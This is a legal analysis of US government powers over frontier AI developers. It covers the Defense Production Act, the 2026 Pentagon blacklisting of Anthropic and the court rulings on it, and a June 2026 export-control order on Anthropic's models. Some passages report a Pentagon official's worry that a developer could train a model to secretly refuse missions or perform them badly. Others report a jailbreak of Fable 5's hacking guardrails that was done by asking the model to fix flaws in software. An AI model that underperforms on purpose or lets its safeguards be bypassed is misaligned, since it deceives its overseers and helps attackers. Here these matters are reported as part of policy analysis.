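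Levin is right that the major questions doctrine did not change the outcome of the tariff case. The case is a poor test of the doctrine's strength, though, because all six justices in the majority thought the government's reading failed even without it. The doctrine matters when a statute's ordinary meaning favours the government, as it arguably did in *West Virginia*. Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case, but Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito accept it in domestic cases, so six justices still endorse some version of it. The three who relied on it did so against a Republican President, which weakens the suspicion of partisanship that Brookings raised.

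The major questions doctrine is less of a danger to a licensing law passed by Congress than Brookings suggested. The doctrine is a rule for reading statutes, so a law that plainly forbids anyone to release a frontier model without a licence would satisfy it. Disputes would then be about what conditions the agency may set for a licence. If the law mentioned only "safety", for example, an agency that refused a licence because a model might put accountants out of work would be relying on that word much as the President relied on "regulate" to impose tariffs.

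## Defense statutes applied to AI developers

Congress has also given presidents broad powers over American companies for national defense. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make AI developers report on their largest models. In 2026 Trump administration officials threatened to use it against Anthropic, then blacklisted the company under two other laws. A judge in California struck down one blacklisting, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on largely the same facts.

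### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Three of its seven titles remain in force. Title I lets the President make companies fill defence orders before other customers' and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a year in prison. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII includes a power to collect information from businesses.

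Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense", so officials can use the Act in many kinds of emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, the government made companies deliver face masks and ventilators on a schedule it set. But the Institute for Law & AI found that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

The Institute describes how a President might use Title I as a partial licensing system. The government could allocate AI chips only to developers that met its safety requirements, or order other developers to do different work first. The Institute thinks this unlikely, because recent presidents have used the Act to increase production rather than restrict it. Title I also forbids the President to control the general civilian market in a material without finding that it is scarce, that it is needed for defence,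 and that there is no less disruptive way to meet that need. A President who rationed chips to keep them from reckless developers would struggle to make that finding.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives companies that act under them a defense against antitrust suits. Developers could use such an agreement to adopt shared safety standards or slow the growth of their training runs, steps that might otherwise look like illegal collusion.

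### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on a president's power to act without a statute also came out of the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that troops would run short of weapons. He ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to take property, but the government called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Truman relied instead on his own powers as President and commander in chief.

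The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had made law, which only Congress may do. Courts now rely more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. A President who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power, because he can use Congress's powers as well as his own.
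2. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends heavily on events.
3. When he defies Congress's wishes, his power is at its "lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had set conditions for taking property, and in 1947 had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during labour disputes.

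A President who required AI developers to get a licence without statutory authority would be in Jackson's second category at best. The President might cite his role as commander in chief, but Jackson wrote that commanding the army and navy does not make a President commander of the country's industries. If Congress had already voted down a licensing bill, the order would look much more like Truman's steel seizure order. A bill that never came to a vote would be weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

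### Reports on models above 10^26 operations

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on section 705, the information power in Title VII. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as genomes. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too. Officials could not use the order to stop a training run or a release.

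The Commerce Department began collecting this information by late January 2024 without issuing a rule. In September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some industry groups doubted that the Defense Production Act reached this far. They argued that Congress wrote it to promote production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI finds both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to administer the Act, and he doesn't have to declare an emergency first.

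The critics had a better argument from past practice. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI sector under section 705 in 1994. It had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of industries that supply the military, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. Information collected under section 705 must also help the government administer the Act. Knowing who has computing power could help it buy AI for defence, but the results of testing whether a chatbot would help a terrorist are less closely connected to administering the Act. Supporters could answer that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

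No court resolved the dispute. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule. The reporting duty would have been easier to defend than a licence under the same Act, because requiring a company to report its activities is a much smaller power than forbidding them. California, New York and members of Congress have since adopted the order's 10^26 threshold.

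### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for some purposes that Anthropic forbids to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but banned its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

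That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting it more than the law did.

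Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

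The Act probably would not have allowed this. Title I mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders for something a company already sells. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may turn down a priority order if the buyer refuses its usual terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a usual term and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model it already had, since the two bans were only promises in a contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If that reply failed, the government would have had only Truman's argument left.

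Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition.

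About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also have military contracts, so a ban that arose from a purchasing dispute could have stopped Anthropic from training or running its models at all.

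Agencies began complying the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received two notices the next day, each citing a different statute. The company estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

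### The government's argument

The government presented the designation as a decision about which supplier to trust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified it in a four-page memorandum. He argued that the military must be able to depend on its software in combat, but that an AI model is a "black box" whose maker can build in hidden biases. A developer with strong views about how the military should use its model might train the next version to refuse certain missions or perform them badly. A contract would not remove that risk, because the Pentagon might never notice the change.

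Government lawyers made a similar point in July, calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*).

Michael also had specific complaints. In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting that December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael thought this behavior showed that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto".

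The general worry is reasonable, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and confirm that it will behave as its developer promised. But this applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. The specific complaints are weak. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the operation.

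### The California judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked all the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. The Pentagon could still choose a different supplier by lawful means.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

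Lin took much of her evidence from the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's records showed no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, although the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting the company for a top-secret clearance.

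The government's conduct also made it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. Three days before he called Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on the company's new model, Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

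The government answered that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It also pointed out that negotiations continued after Anthropic's public statements, which would be odd if officials had wanted to punish it for speaking. Lin thought the officials had made a public example of the company while quietly trying to reach a deal.

Her reading fits the evidence better. Anthropic's refusal to sign explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude or why military contractors could not use it for unrelated work.

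The government also asked the court to apply the more lenient test used when the government acts as an employer or customer. Lin replied that an ordinary customer cannot forbid other companies from dealing with a supplier, and that the measures would fail the lenient test too. This reasoning limits how far the ruling protects AI developers. If the Pentagon had only let the contract end, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case, even if officials disliked what Amodei had written.

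**Due process.** A company has a right to be considered for government contracts on equal terms, though not to receive one. Before officials take that right away and label the company a danger to the country, they normally have to warn it, show it their unclassified evidence and let it respond. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Officials may act without warning in an emergency, for example if a warning would let a suspected terrorist group move its money. Lin found no such urgency here, partly because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude.

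A warning might have changed the outcome, because Michael had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Michael feared that the company could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. He repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March, but left it out of another a week later. The government then relied on the possibility of tampering with future versions.

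The designation Lin reviewed rested on section 3252 of the military code, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems only when there is a risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Lawfare explains that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service got into classified networks with malware on a USB drive. Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms is not a saboteur.

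Hegseth had also skipped the law's safeguards. He had to find that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but he asserted the conclusion without discussing any alternatives. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth instead used one from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. Michael finished it on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

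Anthropic lost its fifth claim, which relied on *Youngstown* to argue that no statute or constitutional power let the President order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked authority of his own to give such an order. *Youngstown* helps a company less when a President tells his own agencies what to buy than when he seizes a steel mill. Anthropic won against the same order on free speech and due process grounds, which apply even when an official has the power he claims.

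### The second statute

After Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because Hegseth had also designated the company under section 4713 of the public contracts code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies have to challenge orders under that section directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Lin could not rule on that designation.

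A three-judge panel upheld it on 25 September, two to one. The two statutes have similar wording, but the courts disagreed on almost everything:

| | Section 3252 (California) | Section 4713 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What might they do? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
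| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could officials act before hearing from Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this statute (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges nevertheless had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion under the other statute.

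According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should mean hostile manipulation, because the phrase ends a list of hostile acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind.

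The majority's reading is possible in plain English, but it leaves the statute with hardly any limit. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review points out that the same logic could cover a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay, or one that sends updates. Officials could then choose which of these companies to designate. Congress could have prevented this by keeping the word "adversary", and anyone drafting an AI statute should expect courts to give weight to differences in wording this small.

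Section 4713 allows a narrower range of orders. Officials can use it to control what the government and its contractors use in government work, but not to keep Claude from the public. This designation covers only work for the Pentagon, and other agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

The panel was also more willing to trust the Secretary's judgment, and accepted that he could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time. On due process, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the judges cited the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. They also noted that Anthropic was able to respond afterwards and did not change the Secretary's mind. War is a better reason for haste than any Lin had found. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to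 reconcile with a danger too urgent to wait for a reply.

On retaliation, the panel found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. The Pentagon had worked with the company through years of its public statements about AI safety, and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin's finding differed partly because she was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies. The contract dispute alone more easily explains a decision to remove Claude from military systems. But the panel's finding goes too far, because the Pentagon's own memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons.

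### From order to relief

Lin issued her preliminary injunction 27 days after the two social media posts and 17 days after Anthropic sued. Her final judgment came on day 181. The steel companies had waited 55 days for the Supreme Court to rule against Truman. Anthropic was partly lucky to get relief so quickly, because the officials had announced their reasons in public. A company facing a confidential order, or one with less money for lawyers, might have waited much longer.

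Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency stay on 11 March, and the judges refused on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. They sped up the case, but their ruling still came 206 days after the designation. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, which would have ended on 1 September. In June, Anthropic also faced an export-control order from a different department.

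The government's appeal from Lin's preliminary injunction has been on hold while the D.C. Circuit case continues. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal her final judgment too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, reported no further action in Lin's case.

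On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one covering nearly every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government saw no legal question of broad significance for the full court to settle.

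Full-court rehearings are rare. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the rehearing request had been reported by 5 December, 277 days after the designation, and contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

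## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a federal licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it. The export statute Commerce used exempts it from most of the public procedure and court review that normally restrain an agency.

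### The voluntary reviews

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the reviews. Officials would measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other outside partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

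The order says that nothing in its section on reviews authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every agency's existing powers, including Commerce's power to license exports. The agencies had until 1 August to design the reviews, so there was no finished review process for Anthropic to complete before it released its next model.

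### From release to shutdown

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, with only a limited group of companies and institutions, because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version, on 9 June. According to Fortune (2026), it had guardrails that stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. It stayed available for a little over three days, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*.

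Commerce's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a given export, without public rulemaking. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China but had never used one to control access to an AI model. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

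The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A wilful violation of the export statute can bring 20 years in prison, so the company could hardly test the letter in court by ignoring it.

Two weeks of daily talks followed, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which he did not explain further. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring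 access the next day.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also came out late and in stages. The administration asked the company to limit the first release, and on 26 June OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government acted after another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that it had found a way around a model's guardrails, known as a jailbreak. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

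David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed it to the government's own assessment and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office within the department.

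Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more limited jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's guardrails before release, and that nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It conceded that someone probably would eventually. It argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

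Commerce did not publish its assessment, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the order reduced the danger very little, because foreigners could still use GPT-5.5. The official's argument about strengthening government systems is better, since even a short delay gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers find them. But an order meant to give defenders a few weeks could have included an end date.

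Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic that spring. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the evidence of retaliation is much weaker than in the blacklisting case. Hegseth did not sign this letter, Commerce withdrew it within three weeks, and the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

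### The legal grounds in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a clause of the Act about emerging technology and on a Commerce regulation about foreign military intelligence.

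Under the emerging-technology clause in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, a group of agencies must first identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States", through a process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce must then control exports of those technologies, and may do so with "interim controls", such as informing one company that it needs a licence. The clause therefore lets Commerce act before it has written a regulation, but only after the agencies have identified the technology.

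The agencies probably had not done so. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and did not need one, because Commerce can issue an is-informed letter without the approvals it would need for an ordinary licence. That may be true of most such letters, but this one relied on a clause that begins with an interagency process. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked about the missing step on 18 June, in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo released as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

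Section 744.22 of the regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order covered citizens of every foreign country. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide rule would work, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in Canada. Lutnick's second letter mentioned "diversion risks", which suggests Commerce had something like this in mind. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

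The diversion argument is too broad. A spy could borrow an American's account as easily as a Canadian's, and the same reasoning would let Commerce control nearly any powerful online service in the world by citing a rule about a few countries' intelligence agencies.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

If an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. An export licence is required only if something has been exported, so Commerce has to identify what was exported.

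Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the export is the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but a rule about weights would not affect a foreign engineer who uses the model without receiving them. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to fix the jailbreak. The answers do cross the border, and Commerce's rules define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. A dangerous answer could therefore be an export, but harmless answers could not. Only the theory that access itself is the export covers every question from every foreigner.

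If the same engineer moves to Seattle on a work visa, nothing crosses a border, so Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule. The U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021) defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rule makes sense for a company that shows secret blueprints to a visiting scientist, but it is harder to say that Anthropic has released its technology to someone who has only read the model's answers.

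*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls that reading "a considerable stretch". Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its regulations also exclude object code from the deemed export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reverse-engineer the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software over the internet is not an export, and all three were still on Commerce's website. The encryption cases of the 1990s did not raise the question of whether access is an export, because Bernstein wanted to publish the program itself.

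Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model to copy its abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Distillation might justify requiring a licence for bulk use, or for customers with links to a rival laboratory, but not for routine tasks such as checking a spreadsheet, because a customer can't copy a model that way.

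Rozenshtein called the legal authority "plausible", in apparent disagreement with the Harvard essay, but he published on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg released the letter, and he also doubted that remote use is an export. He thought Commerce might defend a ban on all access as a precaution against dangerous answers if Anthropic's filters could not stop them. The letter named the models themselves and did not mention any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help someone build, which makes the Harvard view more persuasive. Commerce could have written a more defensible order aimed at hacking assistance.

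In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to American technology. The Senate had not passed it by the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. It is reasonable to infer that House members believed this, but a court might give that little weight. A court gave little weight to a similar argument that a Chinese textile company made about the same export-control statute.

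### What a court could review

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to consult the public and justify their decisions in court, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from nearly all of these duties. Anthropic therefore could not have brought an ordinary claim that Lutnick had failed to explain his decision. *Loper Bright* would not have helped much either, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that the export statute excludes.

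A company can still ask a court to stop an agency that has plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. The D.C. Circuit compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Commerce had put Changji Esquel, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on a list of foreign companies that generally may not receive American exports, accusing it of using forced labour, which the company denied. The clause that created the list refers to threats such as terrorism and weapons programmes, not human rights.

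The court sided with Commerce anyway. Another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the Act, and protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes. To win, the company had to show that Commerce had broken a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory", and the judges refused to infer one from a list of permitted purposes. The company also pointed to a pending bill that would have added human rights to the clause. The judges rejected that argument because Congress may pass a bill just to settle a dispute about what the law already means. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and he also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic on the Pentagon's blacklisting. Eleven days before *Changji Esquel*, the D.C. Circuit (2022) had deferred to Commerce in a case FedEx brought under the same Act.

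These rulings would have weakened Anthropic's best arguments. Its argument about "release" relies heavily on Commerce's own regulations and advisory opinions, and the *Changji Esquel* judges doubted that breaking an agency's regulations is enough for this kind of claim. If Anthropic had objected that nobody had identified its models as an emerging technology, the government could have relied on the "any other action" clause, or on a separate clause about notifying individual companies that they need a licence. The Act does tell officials to use export controls only after fully considering the economic effects, and to keep the system "transparent, predictable, and timely". But a judge would probably treat such instructions as statements of policy that a company can't enforce.

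Anthropic would have had a better chance with the exemption for "informational materials". The Export Control Reform Act copies this exemption from the emergency powers law, although the Harvard essay says that it doesn't apply to export controls. The Act's emerging-technology clause contains a specific prohibition, that the Secretary "may not control" exempt technology. A court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answers qualify for the exemption.

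Constitutional claims also survive. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Webster v. Doe* for this point. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce violated due process by giving it no reasons and no chance to respond before the shutdown. The government would have replied that a warning would have left the jailbreak available for longer. But the government says it had already warned Anthropic when it asked for a pause, so it could presumably have explained its evidence then.

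Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer recommends that other companies consider doing the same. The order ended after 18 days, whereas Anthropic had needed 27 days to get its first injunction in the blacklisting dispute.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding both the export statute and the emergency powers law. Legion also raised the informational-materials exemption. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case.

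Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the question had been whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge answered that question, so Commerce can use the same theory again. If it withdraws each order within a few weeks, it may never have to defend the theory in court.

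### Whether this was licensing

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is worse than an open one. A drug regulator has to tie its decisions to particular risks, publish its reasons and accept appeals. Here, he writes, nobody outside the talks knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough. Anthropic brought the model back with guardrails that block more requests, but the government did not publish a standard that another developer could follow.

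The order plainly imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic. After 12 June, the company needed Commerce's approval to let foreigners use either model, and it could not proceed if Commerce did not respond. But Commerce had not controlled the models' original release, and it had no legal authority over other companies' models. OpenAI could lawfully have refused to limit GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's explanation that this "short-term step" was the best route to a wider release within weeks.

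OpenAI had just watched Commerce shut down a competitor, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. This is closer to a blocking power backed by a threat than to a licence, but a cautious company would treat the two in much the same way and, as with the broadcasters, the threat may be enough to make it comply.

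Anthropic cooperated with testing before the launch and still received the letter, apparently because it would not pause the release when officials asked. Londoño therefore goes too far in concluding that companies will face retaliation if they refuse the government's tests. A developer might reasonably infer that passing the tests offers little protection if officials later change their minds.

The administration's defenders reply that nothing else was fast enough. Sacks described the export order as a last resort, and Just Security concedes that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no alternative to private letters like this one. They have a point, because officials learned of the jailbreak within days of the launch and Anthropic had turned down their request. A new regulation could have taken most of a year, the supply-chain laws would have removed the model only from government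 work, and the voluntary reviews were not ready. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, waiting for Congress would have been irresponsible.

The need for speed justifies skipping a rulemaking, but it does not explain why Lutnick gave no reasons or end date. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of the second crash and still described its evidence. Commerce could have given Anthropic a classified explanation if publishing one would have helped attackers.

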